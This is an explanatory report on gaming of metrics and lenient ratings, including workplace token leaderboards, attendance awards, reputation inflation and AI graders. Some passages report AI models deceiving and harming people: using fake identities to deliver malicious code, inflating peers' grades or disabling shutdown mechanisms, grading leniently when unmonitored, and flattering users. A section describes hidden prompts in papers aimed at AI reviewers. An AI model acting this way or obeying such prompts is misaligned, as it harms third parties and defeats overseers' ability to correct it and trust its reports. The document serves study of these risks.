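During the incident, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was deceiving as "personas", as if they were part of the test. In October 2026, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI investigated whether this belief explained its behaviour (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). They took a summary of the agent's work from just before it submitted the code and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The model then either continued the task in a simulation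 or answered direct questions about the maintainer.

Once the researchers had added about four pieces of evidence of harm, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that continuing would harm a real person and was outside its task. It still continued in every run, even with all 16 pieces. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 runs.

When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for saying no, such as that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also use. Every clearly invalid reason supported the conclusion that would let it carry on. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favoured finishing tasks, though they had no access to the training details. Their evidence also relies on the model's written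 reasoning and answers, which may not reflect what caused its behaviour.

Anthropic published its own assessment on the same day and called the use of false identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Anthropic and AISI shared transcripts and discussed their findings, so their agreement is weaker support than two entirely separate investigations would provide. AISI has also given METR, an evaluation organisation, access for an independent review.

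Other models behaved similarly in simulations. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party. Mythos 5 tried in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and no other model in more than 8%. GPT-6 Astra's actions included creating fake identities, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

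These rates may not carry over to real projects. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, and it might act differently if it thought they were real. The Claude models released after Mythos 5 rarely or never tried to deliver malicious code, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing whether they behave as their developers intend. The researchers could not tell whether these newer models had become more honest or were better at recognising the test.

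## Leaderboards and awards at work

If a workplace leaderboard counts activity, an employee can climb it by having an agent generate that activity, without needing supporters, real or fake. In early 2026, several technology companies ranked staff internally by the number of tokens they used. Tokens are the small pieces of text, about four characters each, that a language model reads and writes. The rankings were meant to encourage people to try AI tools, but some employees gave agents work that nobody needed. The pursuit of a high count became known as "tokenmaxxing".

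The counts accurately recorded the tokens the models processed, but they overstated the amount of useful work done with AI, which many colleagues and managers took them to measure.

### How an agent runs up a count

An agent works in steps. At each step it typically sends the model a record of everything it has done so far, and the model reads it all again. Suppose that each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record. After *n* steps, the model has processed

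1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = 500*n*(*n* + 1)

tokens. A job of 200 steps uses about 20 million tokens, although the record is only 200,000 tokens long. A job of 400 steps uses about 80 million, so doubling the length of the job quadruples the count. Real agents shorten their records when these get too long, which slows the growth, but a long, pointless job can still score far higher than a short, useful one.

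At $5 per million tokens, the 400-step job costs about $400. The employer pays for it, and starting the agent takes the employee about a minute. An employee who wastes tokens this way has no expense to recover, unlike an Amazon seller who bought a fake review for $19.37 and had to earn the money back in sales.

### Meta's ranking

A Meta employee built a leaderboard on the company's intranet and named it "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's Claude models, according to *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026), which relays a report by The Information. The leaderboard covered more than 85,000 employees and listed the top 250, who could earn titles such as "Token Legend" and "Cache Wizard". In 30 days, Meta's staff used more than 60 trillion tokens, or about 700 million each. The top user used 281 billion, about 400 times the average. That is more than 100,000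 tokens a second, day and night, which one person could reach only by running many agents at once.

Munis calculates that this user alone could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million, at $5 per million tokens. At that price, the whole company's use would cost about $300 million. Gergely Orosz, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, estimates $900 million at Anthropic's public prices, but thinks discounts might bring the bill down to somewhere above $100 million. All these figures are estimates, and they include the cost of useful work.

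The evidence of waste comes from anonymous employees. The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard*, which draws partly on The Information, reports that some staff left agents running for hours to raise their token counts. Engineers at Meta told Gergely Orosz that people at the top of the ranking produced throwaway work, and that colleagues could confirm this by reading their prompts. One engineer linked some service outages to careless AI-written code. These accounts agree, but nobody has published an estimate of how many employees took part or what share of the tokens they wasted.

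The leaderboard went offline within two days of The Information's report. In a closing notice, its makers said they were closing it because of "data from this dashboard being shared externally" and did not mention waste. Meta told Fortune that the employee had taken it down without being asked. The company kept a separate, official dashboard of token use for software engineers.

### Amazon's ranking

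Amazon's KiroRank scored staff on their use of AI tools, including the company's coding assistant, Kiro, and gave them badges. A group of employees built it, and Amazon later described it as a beta version that was never "a formal or approved tool". On 12 May 2026 the Financial Times reported that employees were running AI on trivial tasks to climb the ranking (Roytburg, 2026, *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*). Some of them used MeshClaw, a variant of the agent program OpenClaw. Amazon closed KiroRank on 29 May (Fortune, 2026).

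Amazon gave different audiences different reasons for shutting down the leaderboard. According to Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026), an internal announcement said the project had achieved its aim of showing staff what AI could do. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told employees that artificial use had raised Amazon's costs, and added, "Please don’t use AI just for the sake of using AI", according to heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*. HCAMag's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'* reports that the Financial Times got his remarks from unnamed people who had heard them. Employees who spoke anonymously to 404 Media suspected that cheating and cost were the real reasons. If the account of Treadwell's remarks is accurate, they were at least partly right. Amazon has not published what the extra use cost.

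### What staff believed about performance reviews

Amazon told employees that their token counts would not affect their performance reviews. Several told the Financial Times that they thought managers were watching the counts anyway, and one described "so much pressure" to use the tools. The company had also set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI every week, according to heise.

A manager told one employee in a performance review that they were not using AI enough, according to Tech Newsday. The employee then automated prompts that had nothing to do with the job, and called improving the method "the most fun I’ve had at work". Amazon says it does not track individual use as a performance metric. Both accounts can be true, since a manager can bring up AI use without a company policy on it.

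At Meta, the head of human resources told staff in 2025 that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" the following year. In January 2026 the company changed its review system to offer its best performers bonuses of more than 200%, Munis reports. Neither policy mentioned tokens, but employees might reasonably have thought that a high token count would help them.

Some employees cared more about avoiding a low count than about reaching the top. A software engineer who had recently joined Microsoft told Gergely Orosz that they asked an agent questions the company's documentation already answered, although this took ten times as long. The engineer also had the agent build prototypes of features that would never be used. They did both to avoid being seen as someone who "uses too little AI".

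A Salesforce engineer described a desktop tool that showed a minimum expected spend, recently $170 across two coding products. Another tool let staff look up any colleague's spending, and many developers used it to work out the average and spend slightly more. If all developers aimed for 10% above the previous month's average, spending would double in just over seven months without any change in their work. The accounts from Microsoft and Salesforce are anonymous too, and neither shows how common the behaviour was.

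By the summer, companies that had encouraged heavy use were limiting it. Ana Maria Constantin reports in *Tokenminimizing* (2026) that AT&T had restricted some employees' access to GitHub Copilot and that Meta was cutting back staff spending on AI tools. Uber used up its 2026 token budget in the first four months of the year. A Bain consultant said large clients' token costs had been doubling "almost every other month", according to ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026). Ordinary use of agents was also growing quickly, so the share of these bills that came from gaming is unknown.

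### Shopify's usage dashboard

Shopify, which makes software for online shops, built a token leaderboard in 2025, before other companies' leaderboards became known. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, said Shopify later renamed it a "usage dashboard" because it did not want people to compete for the top place. Employees' spending is still visible there and on their internal profiles.

Shopify also added what it calls circuit breakers. If an employee's spending jumps within a day, the company can cut off their access at once, and the employee can restore it if the increase was intentional. Thawar told Gergely Orosz that this had caught runaway agents and exposed faults in Shopify's own systems. Thawar also talks to the heaviest users about what they are doing, and has found cost per token more informative than total spending. Developers with expensive tokens had often been doing in-depth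 work.

The new name probably made less difference than the conversations with the head of engineering, since colleagues can still compare their spending. Someone who left an agent running on a pointless task would have to explain it in those conversations. The circuit breaker is better suited to accidents, because an employee could avoid triggering it by increasing their use gradually. Gergely Orosz thinks Shopify's approach worked, but the evidence is a Shopify executive's account, with no figures for wasted tokens before and after the change.

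### An attendance award in a laundry

None of the reports on token rankings compares similar employees with and without a leaderboard. Two studies from before companies used AI agents make better comparisons.

Gubler, Larkin and Pierce (2016), in *Motivational Spillovers from Awards*, studied an industrial laundry company in the American Midwest. Only one of its five plants introduced an attendance award. To qualify, an employee had to go a month with no unexcused absences and no arrivals more than five minutes late. At a plant-wide meeting, those who qualified put their names in a hat, and one won a $75 gift card. The chance of winning was about one in 15, according to SHRM, so a perfect month was worth about $5 on average. Recognition from managers and colleagues probably mattered more to employees. The data covered 12 months before the award and nine months with it, according to HR Reporter's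 *Free rewards can be costly*.

Employees who had often been late became more punctual, but they did not form a habit: they arrived on time while they could still win, and less reliably once they had lost their chance for the month. Some also called in sick to stay eligible. The rule counted only unexcused absences, so an employee who was running late could keep a perfect record by calling in sick for the whole shift.

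The award also made employees who already had excellent attendance less punctual during periods when they could not win. Employees whose attendance had been above average did their daily laundry work 8% less efficiently after the award began, although the award did not depend on how fast they worked. Gubler and colleagues argue that these employees thought it unfair for the company to start rewarding something they had always done without a reward. An earlier version of the paper estimated that the award reduced the whole plant's productivity by 1.4%.

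According to Roberto (2013), the company's executives ended the scheme after less than a year because they felt it rewarded behaviour they should be able to expect. The plant chose to introduce the award, so this was not a randomised experiment, and something else at the plant could have contributed to the results. The explanation about fairness is also an inference from how people behaved. If it is right, a token leaderboard could have a similar effect on developers who already use AI well when they see a colleague become a "Token Legend" for running a pointless job, though nobody appears to have tested this.

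### GitHub's streak counter

GitHub profiles used to show each developer's current and longest streaks of consecutive days with contributions. On 19 May 2016, GitHub removed both numbers without warning. *How Gamification Affects Software Developers* (Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs, 2020) examined the activity of 433,138 developers before and after the change. Developers could not have prepared for the removal, so any sudden change in their behaviour was probably a response to it.

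| | Before the removal | After the removal |
|---|---|---|
| Streaks of at least 14 days that lasted more than 100 days | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| Days with only one contribution, in streaks of at least 60 days | 36% | 32% |
| Share of contributions made at weekends, all developers | 21.9% | 21.8% |
| Share of contributions made at weekends, developers with streaks of at least 20 days | 24.3% | 24.0% |

The first row compares streaks that began in early 2016 with those that began in early 2017. The other rows compare the year before the removal with the year after.

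Very long streaks became less than half as common after the streak counter was removed. Days with only one contribution, which may mean someone did the minimum to keep a streak going, were most frequent near the end of long streaks. They became less common after the removal, but most remained, so the counter can explain only a small part of them. The change in weekend work was also small. However, when the researchers repeated the calculation with false removal dates from earlier in 2016, they found no drop as large as the one in May.

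Moldon and colleagues also looked at pairs of developers who followed each other. Before the removal, 38.6% of developers who had kept a streak of at least eight days were connected to another developer who had. A year later the figure was 26.5%. They conclude that developers had been copying streaks they saw on one another's profiles. This is plausible, but the earlier figure included streaks from any time in the past, while the later one included only those from the most recent 12 months. Some of the fall would have happened even if nobody had changed their behaviour.

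The researchers identified more than 1,600 developers who had signed up for challenges to write code for 100 days in a row. Many gave up as soon as the counter disappeared, but others continued without it to day 100 and then stopped before day 105.

The study did not measure the quality of the contributions. It suggests that people who logged in only to extend a streak were unlikely to have done useful work, though a single contribution can be valuable. It also notes that developers could fake a streak by editing the dates on their work. With an agent, they would not need to edit the dates, because it could submit a small change every day for as long as they left it running.

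### Do leaderboards spread a new tool?

The main argument for a token leaderboard is that people rarely change how they work without a reason. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, made this point to Roytburg but also worried that Amazon's ranking rewarded use for its own sake. About 30% of developers had little or no trust in what AI tools produce, according to DORA, a research programme on software teams (Conaway, 2026, *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*), and a team cannot benefit from a tool that its members refuse to try. A leaderboard can also identify heavy users who may have good methods to teach others. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that the company's best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive". The Decoder points out that neither Bosworth nor anyone else has published measurements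 to support such claims.

Amazon's announcement that KiroRank had achieved its aim is also weak evidence. AI coding tools were improving and spreading in early 2026, including at companies without a leaderboard, so use at Amazon would probably have risen anyway.

Neither of the older studies found lasting habits, so the effects of such a push may not last. Laundry workers' punctuality slipped when they could not win, and the longest streaks on GitHub became rarer after GitHub removed its streak counter. But people who try an AI tool and find it useful might keep using it after the ranking ends. A short campaign might therefore help people get started.

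But a company does not need to count tokens for this purpose. Jake Paul, an analyst at the research firm Kyle and Co, told SHRM that whether employees use AI is a question about adoption, whereas tokens per quarter is a performance metric. If the target is weekly use, for example, an employee can cheat by sending one pointless prompt a week, which costs the company almost nothing, and has no reason to send more. Competition may even slow the spread of good methods. Conaway cites reports of developers who kept their best prompts to themselves to stay ahead of colleagues.

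### Which features invite gaming

The most obvious weakness of a leaderboard is counting activity instead of results. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) compared AI agents told to use as many tokens as possible with agents told to get correct results at the lowest cost. The second group cost much less and did slightly better on checked tasks. The simulation shows that extra tokens need not produce better work, but it cannot show how employees would respond to a leaderboard, because the researchers told the agents what to aim for.

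Results are harder to define than activity, and people can exploit the definition. The laundry wanted employees at work on time, but its rule made missing a shift better than arriving late. According to heise, Amazon has replaced token counts with "normalised deployments", a measure of how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code. This is closer to what the company wants, but an agent could split one useful change into several small ones, and someone has to decide which code is meaningful.

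A public ranking adds to the problem because, unlike a fixed minimum, it has no point at which employees have done enough. A person in tenth place can always try for ninth. Visible numbers can have a similar effect even without a ranking. GitHub showed only each developer's own streaks, and the Salesforce developers worked out the average for themselves.

The stakes depend on what employees believe, which may differ from company policy. Amazon staff who knew that managers could see the numbers did not believe the company's assurance about performance reviews. The reward can also be small. Some laundry workers called in sick to protect a chance of winning that was worth about $5.

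The main effect of agents is to reduce the effort each extra unit takes. A laundry worker seeking a better attendance record could only qualify every month, while an employee can multiply a token count many times over by leaving an agent running overnight. None of the evidence isolates one feature while holding the others constant, so their relative importance is uncertain. Charging tokens to a team's own budget would give employees a reason to avoid waste, although it might also discourage useful experiments.

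## Lenient ratings by people and by AI

A company that distrusts token counts can ask managers, colleagues or customers to rate the work instead. These ratings can also rise, even if nobody cheats or agrees to trade praise, because most people dislike giving a score that will hurt someone. AI graders are often lenient too, though the causes are less clear.

### How honest raters inflate scores

Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), in *Reputation Inflation*, studied a large website where employers hire freelancers for remote work such as programming and data entry. After each job, the employer rates the freelancer from one to five stars. Between early 2007 and May 2016, the average rating rose from 3.74 to 4.85, and the share of perfect ratings rose from 33% to 85%. Ratings also rose on the four other marketplaces they had data for.

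Better freelancers could explain some of the rise in ratings, so the researchers compared the stars with employers' written comments. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. The researchers also trained a model on early comments to predict how many stars a later comment would have earned under the old standards. The predicted ratings rose much less than the real ones, which suggests that lower standards caused more than half of the increase over six years. An earlier version of the paper, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), put the share at 35–45% or more. Both estimates are too low if comments have also become kinder.

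For a time, the site also asked employers privately whether they would hire the freelancer again, and told them that freelancers and other employers would not see the answer. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", but fewer than 4% gave three stars or fewer in public. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28.4% publicly gave at least four stars. Almost nobody praised a freelancer in private but gave a bad rating in public. The site later switched to a private score from 0 to 10. Over the next few months, private scores fell while public ratings for the same jobs rose.

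The 2019 version of the paper mentions the site's own surveys, in which some employers said they feared retaliation and others said they did not want to harm the freelancer. Either motive would keep ratings high, but neither explains why they kept rising. Filippas and colleagues argue that how much a rating harms a freelancer depends on the ratings everyone else receives. When the average was 3.74, four stars made a freelancer look better than most. With an average of 4.85, four stars look like a warning, so a mildly disappointed employer gives five, which raises the average again and makes four stars look even worse.

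A change after ten months helped to test this explanation. The site began showing future employers an average of each freelancer's private scores. The average combined scores from several employers, so a freelancer could rarely tell who had given a low one. Private scores immediately began to rise, although the tone of the written comments hardly changed. Since freelancers could not easily retaliate against an employer they could not identify, the researchers conclude that employers were trying not to harm the freelancers.

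The timing is good evidence that scores rise once they have consequences, but the motive is less certain. Some employers may not have trusted the site to hide their identity, and freelancers now had a reason to ask for high scores. Filippas and colleagues expect less inflation where buyers and sellers have little personal contact, as on Amazon. Colleagues in a workplace have much more personal contact, and they usually know how a bad review could harm the person they are rating.

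### What AI drafting does to praise and performance reviews

Kudos sells software that employees use to thank one another. The software also sends automated notifications and reminders. According to ADP Marketplace's *Kudos*, a user can enter a few details and get a complete message with one click, in the language they choose. This helps people who are short of time or writing in a second language. But a long, warm message that software wrote in seconds is much weaker evidence that the sender valued the help than one the sender spent ten minutes writing.

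Automatic awards involve even less judgement. If a company starts a recognition flow whenever a deal closes, as Dewey suggests, the award repeats what the sales software has already recorded. A manager who reads the award months later may still mistake it for a colleague's opinion.

Large employers also use AI to draft performance reviews. Dellarocas (2026), in *Gen AI Could Fix Performance Reviews—or Make Them Even Worse*, gives Citi and JPMorgan as examples and says an assistant at Boston Consulting Group reportedly cuts writing time by 40%. Dellarocas, who teaches information systems at Boston University, says managers have always described the same performance very differently, depending on their memory, their storytelling and how well they get on with the employee. AI gives all reviews the same fluent, confident tone, so a manager who barely remembers an employee's work can now submit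 a review that reads as well as one based on careful observation.

JPMorgan lets managers draft reviews with a chatbot but forbids them to use AI to assign scores or decide pay and promotions, according to the insurance magazine Carrier Management. The draft may still influence a manager's score, because chatbots tend to flatter and may play down poor performance. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests that employees may discount praise that AI helped write, asking "Does the boss really think that?" Cappelli also says AI can often assess work more objectively than a manager who is biased or remembers only the last few weeks.

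Dellarocas would have AI look for evidence instead of producing ratings. A manager assessing an employee's strategic thinking would ask it for the memo in which the employee corrected a flawed assumption. Each item would link to the original document so that the manager could check it. Employees would see the evidence first and choose what to include.

That choice gives employees some protection against surveillance, but it also lets them leave out their failures. An employee who knows that memos count can have an assistant write more of them. A manager can still check what a memo changed, which is hard to do with a paragraph of compliments.

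Neither the Kudos page nor Dellarocas's article measures whether AI drafting has made messages more frequent or reviews kinder, or what happens when agents give awards in a recognition scheme. The claim that such tools inflate recognition is therefore a prediction based on how they work.

### Grading a colleague when a low score has consequences

Some companies have one AI agent supervise and assess another. Potter and colleagues tested whether a supervisor grades accurately when a low grade would shut the other agent down, in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026). In one test, the supervisor summarised a year of the agent's financial data and gave a grade of A, B or C under company rules. The data showed steady losses, so the rules required a C, which meant shutdown. In another test, the supervisor marked 20 of the agent's answers, which the researchers had designed to fall below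 the pass mark.

The researchers never told the supervisor to protect the other agent. A file or a stored memory described how well the two had worked together, with a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. The researchers measured inflation as the difference from a baseline, so ordinary marking errors would largely cancel out.

Several models inflated the scores of failing agents to keep them running. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Google's Gemini 3 Pro invented technical reasons for marking wrong answers as right and wrote in its reasoning that this would lift the other agent above the threshold. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to do tasks that would lead to a shutdown, which it called unethical. A refusal leaves the company without a grade but does not mislead anyone. In some cases, a model graded accurately when it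 thought people were monitoring it but inflated scores otherwise, so announced inspections could miss this leniency.

Models were more protective of agents they had cooperated with before, but they also protected agents that had worked badly with them. This finding covers all of the team's tests, including those on tampering with shutdown controls. The highest rate Kahn reports, 99.7% for Gemini 3 Flash, was for disabling a shutdown mechanism, not for inflating grades.

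Other researchers repeated the main tests on five of the models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, test and past relationship. In most tests, the models again protected agents more when those agents had a better record of cooperation. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team then reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up and got different results from those it had published. Google may have updated the model in the meantime.

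The same researchers also replaced the AI colleague with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models tested were about as protective of the human as of the AI agent, though a modest difference could have gone undetected in so few runs. If this result holds, loyalty among AI systems does not explain the leniency. The models may be imitating the human reluctance that Filippas and colleagues measured, or they may have learned in training to avoid harm and now do so too broadly. Dawn Song, who led the original research, told Kahn that her team does not know the cause.

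The tests may exaggerate the problem in practice. Few real graders would see a colleague's trust score together with a rule that a low mark shuts that colleague down. Google DeepMind researchers had found that models rarely schemed to protect themselves unless their instructions stressed the importance of a goal. Song said her team's instructions contained no such language, which addresses that concern but does not make the scenarios realistic. Leniency is also not universal. When Yang gave four models similar shutdown decisions in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, at least one complied fully.

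### Telling a grader what is at stake

A grader may become lenient even if it has no history with the system it is grading. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, had three models judge whether 1,520 chatbot answers were safe. Each model judged every answer four times, with only one sentence of its instructions changed each time. The first version mentioned no consequences. The other three said that low scores would lead to retraining, that low scores would lead to permanent shutdown, and that high scores would lead to release to millions of users.

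The table shows how often the graders flagged subtly harmful answers to one set of questions.

| Grader | No consequences mentioned | Retraining | Shutdown | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.4% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.4% | 31.4% |

All three graders flagged fewer of these answers whenever the instructions mentioned a consequence. The threat of shutdown had less effect than the threat of retraining, so the graders do not seem to have weighed the harm to the rated model. The largest drop in the table came from mentioning release to millions of people, which should have made a grader more careful. Gupta and colleagues did not test an irrelevant sentence, so part of the change may come from adding any sentence at all.

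Across all answers and question sets, the researchers count 58 of 72 comparisons as lenient, but this total includes cases where nothing changed. Leniency also improved some judgements. Qwen2.5 had wrongly flagged 10% of the safe answers to the same questions, and mentioning retraining reduced this to 7.3%.

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. The researchers searched this reasoning for words about the consequences and found none in 4,560 judgements, so anyone checking the grader by reading its reasoning would probably have missed the influence.

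### Grading one's own work

An organisation may use the same model to do a job and to check the result. In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had twelve models answer 420 questions and score all the answers from 1 to 10 without seeing who had written them. Most models gave their own answers higher scores than the other models did. On TruthfulQA, a test with known correct answers, a model's accuracy correlated more strongly with the scores it received from others (0.904) than with the scores it gave itself (0.538).

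Graders may score their own work highly because they favour it, because it is good, or because they are generous to everyone. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 sentences, and repeated the task 30 times. They then graded all 300 sets on a seven-point scale without knowing who had chosen them. The models wrote none of the sentences, so no grader could recognise its own writing style.

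Kimi K2.6 gave its own sets an average of 4.88 and the others 3.79. This gap may reflect the quality of its sets rather than favouritism, since nearly every other grader also ranked them among the best. Two models gave almost everything similar marks. A grader that gives everything about six out of seven will seem to favour its own work if the others give that work lower marks. After excluding those two models and adjusting for quality and strictness, the researchers found no self-preference. They also found none in a separate calculation with all ten models.

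Chae and colleagues then told the graders who had chosen each set, sometimes falsely. The graders scored sets labeled "your own selection" 0.29 to 0.57 points higher, depending on the criterion, than sets labeled "another language model". The scores barely depended on who had actually chosen the set. A company could therefore get a higher score by telling an agent to review "your work" than by hiding the author.

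AI graders may still favour their own writing in tasks that involve style. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared outputs that were similarly familiar to the grader and still found self-preference on programming tasks, though hardly any on health questions. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) describes another experiment, in which 20 graders compared pairs of texts of equal quality. Eight favoured their own model's text and nine favoured the other text. *A Shared Taste* itself finds that models tend to prefer text written by AI, with no detectable extra preference for their own. If so, using a different model as the grader would not remove the advantage of an employee who had AI write a self-assessment.

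### Graders that can see other opinions

Other opinions can influence AI graders, just as the planted votes on Reddit influenced people. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had an agent answer a question, read statements from six invented people and then answer again. Six AI graders rated the second answer twice, once on its own and once with the six statements in view. The answer was the same both times, so any systematic change in its rating came from the statements.

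Visible opinions raised some graders' ratings and lowered those of others, which made scores less comparable. The graders gave correct answers a four or five out of five only 73.3% of the time, compared with 97.5% when they were shown the correct answer. A grader that cannot tell whether an answer is right has more reason to rely on others' opinions of it.

An earlier score can influence a grader in a similar way. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested one model on one numerical task and found that neither asking it to reason step by step nor warning it about the bias reduced the effect.

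### AI-written reviews at scientific conferences

Scientific conferences ask several researchers to review and score each paper before deciding whether to accept it. Some reviewers now have AI write their reviews, although the rules on this differ between conferences. At the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference, Pangram's detector classed 21% of 75,800 reviews as AI-generated. The true share is uncertain. On a random sample of about 600 papers, Pangram's detector classed 24% of reviews as AI-generated, while *Sem-Detect* classed 5% that way.

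AI reviewers can be very generous. For *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), Baumann, Pei and colleagues had AI agents review 60 of the ICLR papers. Agents based on GPT-5.1 gave an average score of 7.3 and those based on Claude 6.1, while human reviewers averaged 4.3.

Generous AI reviewers can change which papers rank highest when only some papers have one. If every paper had the same mix of human and AI reviewers, a general rise in scores would not affect the ranking. ICLR papers had about four reviews each. If three reviewers give a paper an average of 4.3 and the fourth gives it 7.3, its overall average is 5.05, so the paper gains three quarters of a point because of who happened to review it.

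In practice the gap seems smaller. According to an estimate in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026), reviewers used AI for at least 15.8% of ICLR 2024 reviews. In pairs of one AI-assisted and one human review, the AI-assisted review gave the higher score 53.4% of the time. Many of those reviewers probably let AI write the text but chose the score themselves. The same paper cites a finding that fully AI-generated reviews give a narrower range of scores and do not distinguish good papers from bad ones.

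AI reviewers also resemble one another too closely, so three AI reviews contain less independent judgement than three human ones. In the test by Baumann and colleagues, AI scores correlated at 0.49 with each other and only 0.15 with human scores. The AI reviewers also repeated stock questions. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the ICLR reviews appeared in fewer than 1%.

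Among 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers with both human and AI reviews, human scores predicted acceptance better than AI scores did. When one accepted paper was compared with one rejected paper, the accepted one had the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score about 71% of the time. Decision-makers may have ignored reviews that looked AI-generated, so this doesn't prove that human reviewers judged quality better.

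AI reviews can still be useful as comments, even if nobody should trust their scores, because finding a real error helps the author. The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) officially provided AI reviews alongside human ones and surveyed authors, reviewers and committee members. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports 5,834 responses, which favoured the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. Respondents also complained that the AI reviews were too long and gave too much weight to minor problems.

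### Writing for the grader

AI graders often judge text written by the party they are rating, so that party can influence the result. *OSReward (2026)* examined AI graders of agents that operate a computer. In two thirds of their errors, the graders accepted an unfinished task as complete. The graders relied much more on the agent's account of its work than on the screenshots, so they tended to miss a failure when the agent ended by claiming success.

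Authors can similarly exploit AI reviewers by having a language model rewrite their papers. Baumann and colleagues gave a model the source text of a paper and an AI review of it, and asked it to rewrite the paper. A single rewrite, with no new experiments, raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points. The researchers call this "paper laundering". Some of the gain may be deserved, since clearer writing helps readers, but an author could get a higher score this way without improving the research.

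A more blatant method is to hide instructions in the paper, such as a sentence in white text on a white background telling any AI system to recommend acceptance. A human reader won't notice it, but software that extracts the paper's text will pass it to the model. The model receives the reviewer's request and the hidden sentence as one stream of text, and may follow both. Baumann and colleagues report that scientists have already put invisible prompts in papers to obtain positive reviews. Swapping characters or synonyms in carefully chosen places can also raise AI scores.

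Hidden instructions don't affect a reviewer who reads the paper personally. Most conferences ban them and reject any paper found to contain one. Organisers have themselves used marked files to catch reviewers who break the rules on AI. Laundering is harder to ban because conferences generally let authors use AI to improve their writing, and an author who does so to please an AI reviewer may submit much the same text as one who wants to help human readers.

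## Agents trained or selected on ratings

Unlike an author who deliberately rewrites a paper to please an AI reviewer, an agent can come to inflate its ratings without anyone intending it, because developers use ratings to decide how the next version will behave.

### How approval shapes the next version

Chatbot developers may train a model to produce more answers like those users gave a thumbs-up, or release whichever of several versions users liked best. Users approve of correct and helpful answers, but also of some that flatter them or hide bad news. A thumbs-up doesn't show which kind of answer received it, so training on thumbs-ups can make both kinds more common.

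Training a chatbot on user ratings can make flattery common even if users only slightly prefer it. Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's answers flatter the user, and that users approve of 60% of these and 50% of the rest. If the next version imitates only the approved answers, 0.06/(0.06 + 0.45), or about 11.8%, of its answers will be flattering. Each round multiplies the ratio of flattering answers to others by 60/50, so after 12 rounds about half of all answers flatter the user. The approval rate rises from 51% to 55% over those rounds, which the developer could easily mistake for better service. Developers also train on other signals, such as whether an answer is correct, and these can limit flattery.

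### Competing for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this process on two small models that anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two versions of each message, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o mini chose between them. El and Zou then trained each model on the versions that most of the audience preferred. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of both versions.

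The trained models then competed with the originals on 1,024 new products, candidates or stories per task. The instructions told the models to be truthful, and GPT-4o checked their messages for false claims. The table shows the results for text feedback.

| Task and model | Win rate against the original | False claims before training | False claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
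| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The paper's headline figures are more dramatic: a 6.3% gain in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in social media engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The two social media figures come from the same model and training method, but the sales and vote pairs each combine results from different models or training methods. The 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more misleading pitches out of 1,024.

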